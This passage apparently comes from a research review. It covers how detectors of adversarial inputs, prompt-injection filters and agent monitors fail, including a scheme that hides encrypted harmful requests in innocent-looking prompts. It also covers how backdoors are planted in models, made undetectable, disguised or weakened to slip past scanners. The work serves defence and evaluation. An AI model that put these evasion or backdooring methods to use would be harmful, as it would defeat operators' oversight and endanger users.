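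Sets of 50 handwritten digits were enough for the test to detect a single-step attack in all 200 trials. Detecting an attack that changed only a few pixels required sets of 100. The test failed to detect one attack on decision trees, which changed about one pixel per digit, even with sets of 500.

This test needs a whole set of attacks, so an operator who receives one attack among thousands of requests can't use it. Grosse and colleagues therefore also added a class for adversarial examples to the classifier and trained it on some of them. It then recognised 99.9% of the single-step attacks and 84% of the few-pixel attacks, while its accuracy on ordinary digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. However, they concede in a footnote that attacks based on optimisation, which take more computation, get past the defence.

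Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including both of Grosse and colleagues' methods. They first used a strong attack designed without knowledge of the detector, and six of the ten already did much worse than their inventors had believed. An attacker who knows the detector can treat it and the classifier as a single classifier with one extra answer, "attack", and search for a small change to the input that produces any other wrong answer. Carlini and Wagner used variations on this idea to get past all ten detectors.

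| What the detector relied on | How it failed |
|---|---|
| An extra "attack" class in the classifier | An informed attack always succeeded, with changes about 10% larger |
| A separate network that looked at the picture | An informed attack always succeeded, again with slightly larger changes |
| A separate network that read the classifier's inner layers | An informed attack needed changes 34% larger, which were still invisible |
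| Activity in patterns that hardly vary among ordinary pictures | The difference existed only for digits, and attackers could avoid those patterns |
| A classifier that ignored all but the picture's main patterns | It was easier to fool than an ordinary network of a better design |
| The main patterns in the classifier's inner layers | It flagged more than 90% of ordinary pictures |
| A statistical comparison of whole sets of pictures | It missed sets of 100 altered digits and of 10,000 altered photographs |
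| Similarity, in the last inner layer, to training pictures with the same label | 80% of altered photographs looked more typical than the originals |
| Whether the answer varied when parts of the network switched off at random | An attack that fooled many random versions at once succeeded 98% of the time |
| Whether blurring the picture changed the answer | The attacker included the blur in the calculation and needed no larger changes |

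Some of the detectors relied on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Its images have a border that is nearly always black, and a typical attack brightens it slightly. A test can catch these attacks by checking for the brighter border, but an attacker can evade it by leaving the border alone, and the test doesn't carry over to photographs, which have no such border.

The detector that switched off parts of the network did best. It caught 95% of attacks on photographs when the attacker didn't know about it, and 60% in Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to get around it. They then worked out that their search was failing for technical reasons, which made the defence look better than it was, and changed the search. The new attack had to alter photographs about five times as much as before, though people still couldn't see the changes.

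Attackers also didn't need to see the detector itself. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own version of the extra-class defence on different data and attacked that, 98% of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the original. These findings fit the view that the attacker gains by moving second. But the ten detectors that failed were simple, and their failure can't show that another detector will fail too.

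### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave an argument that applies to every detector. In the proof, a detector is a classifier that can also reject inputs. It is robust at distance ε for a picture x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels each altered version within ε of x.

From this detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything and holds at distance ε/2. It handles an input z in two steps:

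1. Run the detector on z. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects z, search all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that the detector accepts, and output the label of that input.

Suppose an attacker has moved x to z with a change of at most ε/2. The detector accepts x, and it gives the right label to every input it accepts within ε of x. If it accepts z, then, the label is right. If it rejects z, the search for an accepted input within ε/2 of z will succeed, because x is one. The search may find a different input, x′, first. But x′ is at most ε/2 from z, and z is at most ε/2 from x, so x′ is at most ε from x and the classifier still gives the right label.

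Error-correcting codes have the same property. Suppose a sender transmits 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver sees a mixture of 0s and 1s and knows that something went wrong. If noise flips only one, the receiver can also repair the message by choosing the closer valid message, so 010 becomes 000. Two flips can turn 000 into 011, which is closer to 111, so the repair fails. The code can therefore detect two errors but correct only one. In Tramèr's proof, the rejected picture is like the garbled message, and the classifier repairs it by looking for a valid picture nearby.

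The converse also holds. A defender can turn a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2 into a detector that is robust to changes of size ε by rejecting every input whose label changes anywhere within ε/2 of it. Marro and Lombardi's Counter-Attack uses a check of this kind. So detection is easier than classification, but with unlimited computing power the difference is only a factor of two in the size of the change.

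Tramèr used this construction to examine the figures for 14 published detectors. One detector for CIFAR-10 had supposedly kept 75% accuracy against changes of length up to 2.9. If that were true, the construction would give a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes of length up to 1.45, while the best known classifier had 30%. The figures for 12 of the 14 detectors implied classifiers far more robust than the best known at the time, but none of the papers mentioned this. In one test on handwritten digits, the attacker was allowed changes larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so a real attacker could often have replaced one digit with another. Most of the inventors had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks.

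### What the proof leaves out

The classifier constructed in the proof would be far too slow to use. To search all changes of up to four brightness steps per colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture, it might have to check 9^3072 pictures. The proof therefore does not rule out a fast detector for a task where no fast classifier is robust.

Tramèr's construction turns a detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2, but the resulting classifier is computationally inefficient. Tramèr doubts that this inefficiency matters much for images, because nobody knows how to use unlimited computing power to build a more robust classifier, and a shortage of training data seems to be the tighter limit. The construction uses no extra training data, so a detector robust at ε needs at least as many examples as a classifier robust at ε/2. The theorem by Schmidt and colleagues that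 robust classification needs more data therefore applies to detectors too.

Artificial tasks show that limits on computing power can help or hurt a detector. Garg and colleagues use a signature check, a fast detector that attackers with realistic computing power can't fool. In the task by Degwekar and colleagues, an altered input looks ordinary to anyone without the secret key, so noticing the alteration is as infeasible as correcting it.

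Certified defences offer some evidence about images, since their accuracy figures are backed by proof. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier kept 39% accuracy against changes of up to 4/255 per colour value, and a certified detector kept 37% against changes of up to 8/255. When both limits were doubled, the classifier kept 33% and the detector 32%. These results are close to what the factor of two predicts, although the detector was fast enough to use.

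Tramèr's proof also needs a measure of distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, meaning that two changes made in succession never move an input further than the sum of their sizes. The usual ways of measuring the size of a sticker don't satisfy this, and text has no agreed measure. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, note that the proof doesn't apply when attackers may send any input and both sides have limited computing power. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites a proof by Gluch and Goldwasser that, for some tasks with many acceptable answers, identifying adversarial inputs is strictly harder than correcting the model's answers with extra computation.

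### Filters that are weaker than the model

Filters such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers have to run on every request, so they are usually much smaller than the language model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that for some language models, every prompt filter that runs much faster than the model must fail.

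The proof depends on time-lock puzzles, which a sender can make quickly but take a set amount of work to solve. In the classic version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times, each time keeping the remainder after division by n. Every squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help. But n is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who knows them can compute the result faster.

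Take n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10, or 1,024. The sender knows that 77 is 7 × 11, and can therefore replace the exponent 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4. The answer is 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes that are hundreds of digits long and far more squarings.

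In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. A program that writes innocent prompts uses random bits to choose between plausible next words. The attacker gives it these bits instead, and it produces a prompt that reads like any other. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. The filter doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the answer it can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

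The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers have not proved. It also assumes that innocent prompts are varied enough to hide a message in, and that the filter can't see inside the model when it runs. In two variants, Ball and colleagues use more standard cryptographic assumptions and defeat any filter with realistic computing power, even one slower than the model. But these variants require the model to share a secret key with attackers or have a public key that they can use.

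A filter that checks a model's answers has more information than one that checks only prompts. Ball and colleagues start with any harmless model and construct a second one that is about as fast but gives harmful answers. No efficient filter can distinguish the two models' answers, even if it runs for longer than the models do. The result assumes that neither the model nor the filter has access to the standard of harm, which Ball and colleagues compare to a business plan whose bad effects appear only later. In the proof, though, an answer counts as harmful because it contains a message locked in a puzzle that would take any realistic reader too long to solve, so the theorem is less troubling than the one about prompts.

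An operator might also rewrite each prompt to scramble anything hidden in it. Ball and colleagues prove that this can fail too, if text can be marked in a way that survives the rewriting.

Nobody is known to have trained a model to solve puzzles hidden in its prompts, and Ball and colleagues accept that their models behave in a contrived way. They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, and give the example of a 2016 attack on Ethereum contracts that stole more than $60 million. Such cases are a reason for caution but aren't evidence about any particular model. The theorem rules out a fast filter that works for every model, which matters most to operators who didn't train their model and can't be sure what someone has hidden in it. A filter could still work well for one ordinary model, and the theorem doesn't cover detectors that read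 the model's internal signals.

### When attacks are rare

Even a filter that works well can be of little use if hardly any requests are attacks. Suppose a service receives a million requests, ten of which are attacks. Its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests. It will flag about 9.9 attacks and

0.01 × 999,990 ≈ 10,000 ordinary requests

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each would need more than 800 hours to find the ten attacks, and a system that blocked every flagged request would turn away 10,000 legitimate ones. In general, if a share π of requests are attacks, and the filter flags a share T of attacks and a share F of ordinary requests, the share of alarms that are real is

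πT / [πT + (1 − π)F]

Suppose 10 in every million requests are attacks, and a filter catches 99% of them with a 1% false-alarm rate. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 9.9 real ones. Catching every attack would add only 0.1 real alarms, so it would barely change the share of alarms that are real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.001%, or one request in 100,000.

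Operators can do better by counting alarms for each user. Suppose a weaker filter flags 60% of attacks and 1% of ordinary requests, and the operator investigates anyone who sets off five alarms. An attacker who makes 15 attempts will reach five alarms about 99% of the time, while an ordinary user who sends 100 requests will do so only about 0.3% of the time. With ten attackers among a million users, the operator would still have to investigate about 3,400 innocent people. These figures assume that alarms are independent, which they often aren't. For example, someone who writes about computer security may set off the filter every day. This method would also miss an attack like EchoLeak, which needed only one email.

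Published tests can hide how many of a detector's alarms would be false in real use, because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that also included normal cases. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculates what share of two trained detectors' alarms would be real as injections become rarer. At one injection per hundred inputs, the shares are 43% and 28%. At one per thousand, they are 7% and 4%.

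### Injection detectors in 2026

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) is the most useful recent test of detectors that operators can install. An agent's detector has to screen whatever the agent's tools return, such as emails, bookings and confirmation messages. Liu ran fifteen released detectors on tool outputs from two sets of simulated agent tasks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and on BIPIA, an older set of documents with planted instructions.

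With their standard settings, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0% and more than 90% of harmless tool outputs. One detector, PIGuard, classified the message "Password updated" as an attack with complete confidence. It flagged about 30% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, which would have stopped 60% of the tasks, because most tasks involve several outputs. Even a 1% false-alarm rate would stop nearly a tenth of tasks if an agent read ten outputs per task.

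Liu then set each detector to a 1% false alarm rate and measured the share of attacks it caught. PIGuard caught 95% on BIPIA and 2% on AgentDojo. Its training data had included more than a thousand BIPIA inputs, so its high BIPIA score mostly reflected familiarity with the benchmark. The best detector, from Horizon-Labs, caught 82% on AgentDojo, 100% on τ-bench and 38% on BIPIA. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 69%, 58% and 10% on the same three benchmarks. Injections that ask for an unrelated, harmless-looking task were especially hard to detect. No detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of them.

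These results are better than the 2017 detectors' in one respect, since a few products now catch most of the familiar attacks on agents with very few false alarms. But all the attacks were fixed in advance, and Liu treats the detection rates as upper limits. The test did not include closed commercial detectors. On a different mixture of attacks, *From Detection to Decision* (2026) found that detectors caught only 0.9% to 12.5% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate, and concluded that none was fit to block requests without human involvement.

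Other detectors examine records of agents' actions. Abbasi and colleagues trained one on which tools agents called and on features such as the length of the tools' replies. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about twelve false alerts for every true one. It also relied on text that the attacker writes, and when the researchers lengthened that text, the share of hijacked sessions it caught fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer injections would still have worked on an agent.

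A large language model is a better judge but costs more. Abbasi and colleagues ran AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that uses a model to judge whether each action serves the user's goal. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, it caught 88% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of ordinary ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, about one alert in three would be real. If ten in a million were, about one alert in 4,300 would be real. On a second set of tasks, only about one alert in 19 would be real at the 2% rate.

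*SkillHarm* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in tests of two recent models as guards against attacks delivered through files that teach an agent new skills. GPT-5.6 Terra missed only 4% to 12% of successful attacks but blocked 40% to 42% of the runs in which no attack had succeeded. Sonnet 5 blocked fewer of those runs, 14% to 26%, but missed 36% to 44% of the successful attacks.

### Evidence that would settle the question

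For language models, a fair comparison would give the same attackers the same amount of time against a model with and without a detector, and count how many more attempts they need when the detector is there. Carlini and Wagner did something like this for images, but measured the size of the change to the image instead of the number of attempts. Jain and colleagues' contests between language models would be a good starting point. Most of the 2026 tests can't be used to answer the question because their attacks don't adapt to the detector.

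The comparison would also need a false-alarm rate that operators could tolerate, and evidence that the detector achieves it. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that several filters raised no false alarms on 125 harmless requests, which is consistent with a true rate of up to 2.9%. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised none on 1,872 outputs in Liu's two sets of agent tasks, which by the same calculation allows a rate of up to about 0.2%. To be equally sure of a rate below one in 100,000, a tester would need about 370,000 harmless requests without a false alarm. Only operators have realistic traffic on that scale, and they would also have to estimate how many attacks it contains, which is difficult when a successful attack looks normal in the log.

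Tramèr's factor of two offers a way to test this on images. If a detector withstood years of adaptive attacks at 8/255 with much higher accuracy than the best classifiers have at 4/255, noticing an attack would be considerably easier in practice than withstanding one. If detectors instead keep matching classifiers at half the budget, as certified detectors have, then the amount of computation, which the proof ignores, probably makes little difference.

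## Whether a backdoor in a trained model can be found

An attacker has to plant a backdoor before the operator puts the model into use. The operator can then examine the finished model for as long as they like, so the defender, unusually, moves second. But usually only the attacker knows the trigger.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model to approve or reject loan applications. The bank tests the model on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a way to get any application approved by changing a few details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Only the company can work out the right changes, and it could sell them to applicants.

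The bank's test misses the backdoor because it uses ordinary applications. If one application in ten billion contained the trigger by chance, a test on a million applications would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including one. Even then, the backdoor would add only one error to the total.

Language models with backdoors also do well on ordinary tests. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoored models with models trained on the same data without the poison. Average accuracy on four standard tests differed by no more than about 2.5%.

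### 250 poisoned documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor without supplying the model, because language models learn from text on the public web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found otherwise in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They trained the largest on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest.

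The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 meant the text had noticeably broken down. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were never enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

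In smaller experiments with other behaviours, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data. One backdoor made a model switch from English to German. Another made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse, and increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on that backdoor's success.

The behaviour tested in the main experiment was fairly harmless, since gibberish makes a model useless but doesn't help anyone steal data. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for behaviours such as writing insecure code, which are harder to plant. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they continued training the language-switching models on clean text, those backdoors slowly weakened.

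Anthropic considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. It also thinks attackers have more trouble getting their text into a training set than writing enough of it. But poisoned documents are also hard for the defender to find. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training text would contain about 155 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. Someone who downloads a finished model usually can't search the training text.

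*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) partly explains why so little poisoned data is enough by calculating how strong a trigger must be when a share π of the training examples is poisoned. The required strength grows as π^(−1/2) for a linear model, but only as π^(−1/4) for a simple network that learns its own features. If the poisoned share is 10,000 times smaller, the trigger must be 100 times stronger in the linear model but only 10 times stronger in the network. The effect on ordinary accuracy is at most proportional to π², so an auditor who watches accuracy would see almost no change.

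### A backdoor that no black-box test can find

An attacker who controls the whole model can do better than poisoning. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no inspector with realistic computing power can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. The inspector may have black-box or white-box access.

Their black-box construction uses digital signatures and works with any classifier:

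1. The attacker creates a secret key that makes signatures and a public key that checks them.
2. The attacker adds a check to the model, which treats one part of every input as a message and another part as a possible signature.
3. If the signature is valid for that message, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Otherwise it answers as before.

In the bank's case, the company would sign most of the application with its secret key and write the signature into digits that nobody looks at closely. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the bank would have to forge a signature, which no feasible amount of testing will do if the signatures are secure. Even a collection of doctored applications wouldn't help the bank make another, because each signature is valid only for its own message.

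An inspector who can read the weights still can't forge a signature, but might notice the added check. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues didn't try to hide the check. A bank that found an unexplained signature check in its loan model could reject the model without seeing the backdoor work.

Their white-box result hides the backdoor from this inspector too, but covers only some simple networks. In the main example, the network has a single hidden layer, and each unit in it calculates

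cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers, b is a random number, and g · x is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Training leaves g and b alone and sets only the weights that combine the units' outputs. The answer is +1 or −1, depending on the sign of the total.

The attacker chooses the lists g so that they look random but have a hidden regularity. For a secret key k, every g · k is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input therefore moves each unit by half a cycle, and

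cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)

Every unit changes sign, so the model's answer does too. Distinguishing the attacker's lists of numbers from truly random ones would require solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe is hard. The attacker only needs to change the random numbers used in training, not the training data or program.

Unlike with the signature version, anyone who sees an altered input next to the original can subtract the original to get k, then use k on any other input. Training also changes every layer in most networks, which might destroy the hidden regularity. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call the result a proof of concept, and it doesn't show that anyone can hide a backdoor this well in a language model.

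Undetectable backdoors limit what an inspector can certify. Suppose an honest training method produces classifiers with no adversarial examples. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in such a classifier, it will have an adversarial example near every input, yet no efficient inspection could distinguish it from an honestly trained one.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024; presented at the theory conference STOC in 2025), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

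Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over the model's answers for noisy copies of an input, can remove a backdoor that relies on a small change to the input. But an attacker who supplies the model can make it wrong throughout the area around a chosen input, so most of the noisy copies get the wrong answer. This area can be such a small share of all inputs that the model's average accuracy barely changes.

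Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead query the model at random inputs, which may be far from the original input, and use the answers to work out the correct answer for the original. This requires the correct answers to follow some mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer for a whole number x from 0 to 100 is the remainder when 3x + 5 is divided by 101. A backdoored model gives the correct answer everywhere except at x = 10, where it answers 0 instead of 35.

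The buyer knows that the rule is a straight line in this arithmetic, but doesn't know the numbers 3 and 5. To check x = 10, they pick a random step, say 40, and ask the model about 50 and 90. The model correctly answers 54 and 73. On a straight line, the answer at 10 must be as far from the answer at 50 as that is from the answer at 90, so it is

2 × 54 − 73 = 35

The buyer has recovered the right answer without learning that the model was wrong at 10. The method fails only if the random step is 0, which has a 1 in 101 chance of happening. The buyer can repeat the method and take the most common result.

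The attacker can't easily prevent this, because each query on its own is equally likely to be any input. To reliably spoil the answer at 10, the attacker would have to make the model wrong on a large share of all inputs, which an ordinary accuracy test would reveal. Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain the same method for polynomials in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of MIT lecture notes. A polynomial of degree d needs d + 1 queries, and each round is right at least two-thirds of the time if the model errs on at most 1 in 3(d + 1) inputs.

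Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove versions of this for data whose labels nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or a shallow decision tree. The buyer doesn't need to see the weights, and the method takes less work than training a new model. But it works only if the true labels follow such a pattern, and none is known for photographs or language. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any useful equivalent.

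They also describe a way to prevent some backdoors, in which the trainer proves cryptographically that they followed an agreed procedure, using random numbers from an honest party. This would stop the attack on random numbers, but it still takes too much computation for large models. A trainer could also follow the procedure correctly on poisoned data.

### Teaching a model a secret rule

The signature backdoor is so hard to find because the attacker writes it directly into the model. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker can't make a backdoor this hard to find by poisoning data if the poisoned labels are the only way the secret rule enters training.

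The rule decides which inputs count as triggers. The attacker uses it to label a set of training examples, pairing triggers with the malicious response and other inputs with normal responses. If the attack works, the trained model gives the malicious response to new triggers but not to other inputs. Anyone can then tell whether an input is a trigger by running the model and checking its response, so the training program has learned the rule from the examples.

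A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same program and learn the rule too. If no efficient program can learn the rule from examples, as with a secure signature, poisoning can't plant it. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the model only through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if that remainder was at least 512.

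With 10,000 trigger examples of the easy rule, the attackers' models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defenders' models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. With the hard rule, both sides' models scored between 48% and 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The attackers' models scored 82% to 87% on the examples they had trained on, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

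The two sides also did about equally well on three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. The attackers' accuracy was 79% to 90% and the defenders' was 80% to 88%.

The main weakness of this result for a defender is that it assumes they have labelled examples of triggers, and a defender with such examples already knows there is a backdoor. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't automatically provide these examples, and that an attacker can make them hard to obtain. The theorem also doesn't cover an attacker who designs the poisoned inputs around the secret or changes the weights directly.

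One experiment partly addresses the problem. The rule required between one and ten particular strings to appear together. Kaneko used an existing search method to suggest likely triggers, then labelled them by whether the backdoored model misbehaved. With one or two strings, defenders who got their examples this way needed no more than defenders given correct labels. With three to eight, they needed roughly three times as many. With ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples. Kaneko also gave the search the exact response the backdoor produces, which a real defender might not know.

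So with poisoned data, the defender's difficulty is finding triggers, not working out the rule afterwards. This is better for the defender than the signature case, where a defender could collect any number of triggers and still be unable to make or predict another. Poisoning also offers attackers less protection according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), which reports that no earlier poisoning attack comes with a proof that it is undetectable and that some leave visible traces in the model's internal activity.

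### Backdoors that rarely fire

Researchers usually count a backdoor as successful if it works on more than 90% of triggered inputs. Riaz and Yu (2026) show in *Low-ASR Backdoors* that an attacker can be better off with a much lower rate. They planted standard backdoors in image classifiers, then weakened them with further training until only a small share of triggered images produced the attacker's label. Accuracy on images without the trigger stayed about the same.

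Four well-known detectors found the original backdoors and missed the weakened ones. One of them, DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger and scores how well it works. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.91 for the original backdoor, 0.16 for the weakened one and 0.11 for a clean model. Another, FreeEagle, flags any CIFAR-10 model that scores above 1. The original backdoor scored 2.5 and the weakened one 0.2.

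The attacker can still use such a backdoor by keeping a private copy of the model and trying many variants of an input until one works. Suppose the backdoor fires on 2% of triggered inputs, independently each time. An inspector who runs 50 triggered tests sees nothing with probability

0.98^50 ≈ 36%

An attacker who tries 200 variants on the private copy finds at least one that works with probability

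1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

The attacker then sends only the successful variant to the real system.

The inspector in this example already knows the trigger, which is unusual, so they could run 149 tests instead of 50 and have a 95% chance of seeing the backdoor fire. But if a clean model also gives the attacker's label by mistake on 1% of such pictures, one hit would not show that the model has a backdoor. The inspector would need about 1,550 tests to distinguish a rate of 2% from a rate of 1% with a 5% risk of error in each direction. The attacker may also need more tries, because variants of the same picture tend to succeed or fail together.

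An attacker with a private copy of the model could also make ordinary adversarial examples, which need no backdoor. Riaz and Yu found that this took about 30 computation steps on a clean model, compared with about two for an input containing the trigger on a model with a weakened backdoor. Reducing the number of colour levels and blurring the picture undid 80% of the ordinary attacks but almost none of the backdoor attacks. The backdoor therefore seems to give the attacker an advantage over using ordinary adversarial examples, though the experiments covered only fairly small image classifiers.

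### What the attacker gives up to stay hidden

Weakening a backdoor makes it less useful, and attackers who poison data face a similar trade-off. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) treats effectiveness and avoiding detection as competing aims, which an attacker must balance according to how much risk they will accept.

More poison generally makes a backdoor easier to find. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) tested detectors against four stealthy kinds of trigger, with 10% of the training pictures poisoned. One detector was right 66% to 98% of the time, depending on the trigger, and an improved version was right 88% to 100% of the time. Both did much worse at lower poisoning rates. The 10% rate is more than 60,000 times the share of poison in the training data of Souly and colleagues' largest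 model, so these results are weak evidence about attacks that use a few hundred documents.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that making the trigger more prominent in the training data makes the attack more successful up to a point, then less successful. The mathematics covers simple classifiers, but experiments with a deeper image network showed the same pattern.

To disguise backdoors in language models, Hughes and colleagues trained the models to keep their internal activity on ordinary inputs close to that of a clean model. Backdoors meant to stop a model refusing harmful requests then worked only about 9% of the time, compared with about 39% without the disguise. Backdoors that made answers negative in tone still worked about 68% of the time in the smaller models. The disguise ruined the largest model they tried, which had 8 billion parameters, and its score on one standard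 test fell from about 78% to 25%.

An attacker therefore can't always make a backdoor both reliable and hidden, but for some behaviours the attacker gives up little by compromising. A backdoor that works 9% of the time may also be good enough for an attacker who can practise on a private copy of the model.

### Scanners for language models

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that looks for backdoor triggers without prior knowledge of the triggers or the behaviour they set off. It relies on language models' tendency to memorise some of their training data. Given the right starting input, a backdoored model often reproduces pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.

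The scanner collects this text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the model's next words unusually predictable. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover it exactly.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights and works best when the trigger always produces the same response. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for a backdoor that produced varied insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested. The paper adds that an attacker could train a model to ignore phrases that only resemble the trigger. Souly and colleagues' language-switching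 backdoors already ignored most such phrases.

A model's output may also contain very little evidence of a backdoor when the trigger is a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports an experiment with a backdoor triggered by obsessive messages about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it. The experiment tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner but not the full scanner, which uses special starting inputs and further checks.

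Hughes and colleagues ran a broader test on about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. Their defender could see the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data and no clean model for comparison. Three methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it, but found other strings that made the models misbehave, much as an ordinary jailbreak does.

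A simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger to the list, tried each candidate on about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often the model misbehaved. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and was in the top three in 17. In some of the others, the model had barely learned the backdoor or was so easy to mislead that many random tokens worked as well as the trigger.

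The researchers put the trigger on the list themselves, so the result shows that a defender can often recognise a trigger after trying it. A defender can feasibly find a single-token trigger by trying every token in a vocabulary of, say, 100,000, but there are 10^25 possible sequences of five such tokens. One of the attacks had no fixed phrase and made the model negative about a particular person whenever that person came up. A defender who didn't suspect that this person was the target would have little reason to test for it.

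A defender may be able to suspect a backdoor without knowing the trigger. Some backdoors changed a model's score on a test of truthfulness by up to 10%, while its other scores hardly changed. But this comparison used a clean version of the same model, which a buyer seldom has. The defender can also wait for the trigger to arrive and flag it then. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies this version of the problem because undetectable backdoors rule out a general method for detecting backdoors by inspecting the model alone.

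### A fair contest between attackers and scanners

For poisoned models, a blind contest would give much better evidence than current tests. One group, knowing how the scanners work, would plant backdoors in some models and mix them with an equal number of clean ones. The other group would receive only the weights, with no hint of the trigger or the behaviour. The organisers would report how many backdoors the scanners found at a fixed false-alarm rate and how often each backdoor worked, including for an attacker who could practise on a private copy.

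The models should also have gone through the training that turns them into assistants, since nobody yet knows how many backdoors planted through a few hundred web documents would survive it. Defenders would have the advantage against poisoning if attackers could evade the scanners only by making their backdoors nearly useless. If useful backdoors regularly evaded the scanners, Kaneko's theorem would help defenders little, because they would lack the trigger examples it requires.

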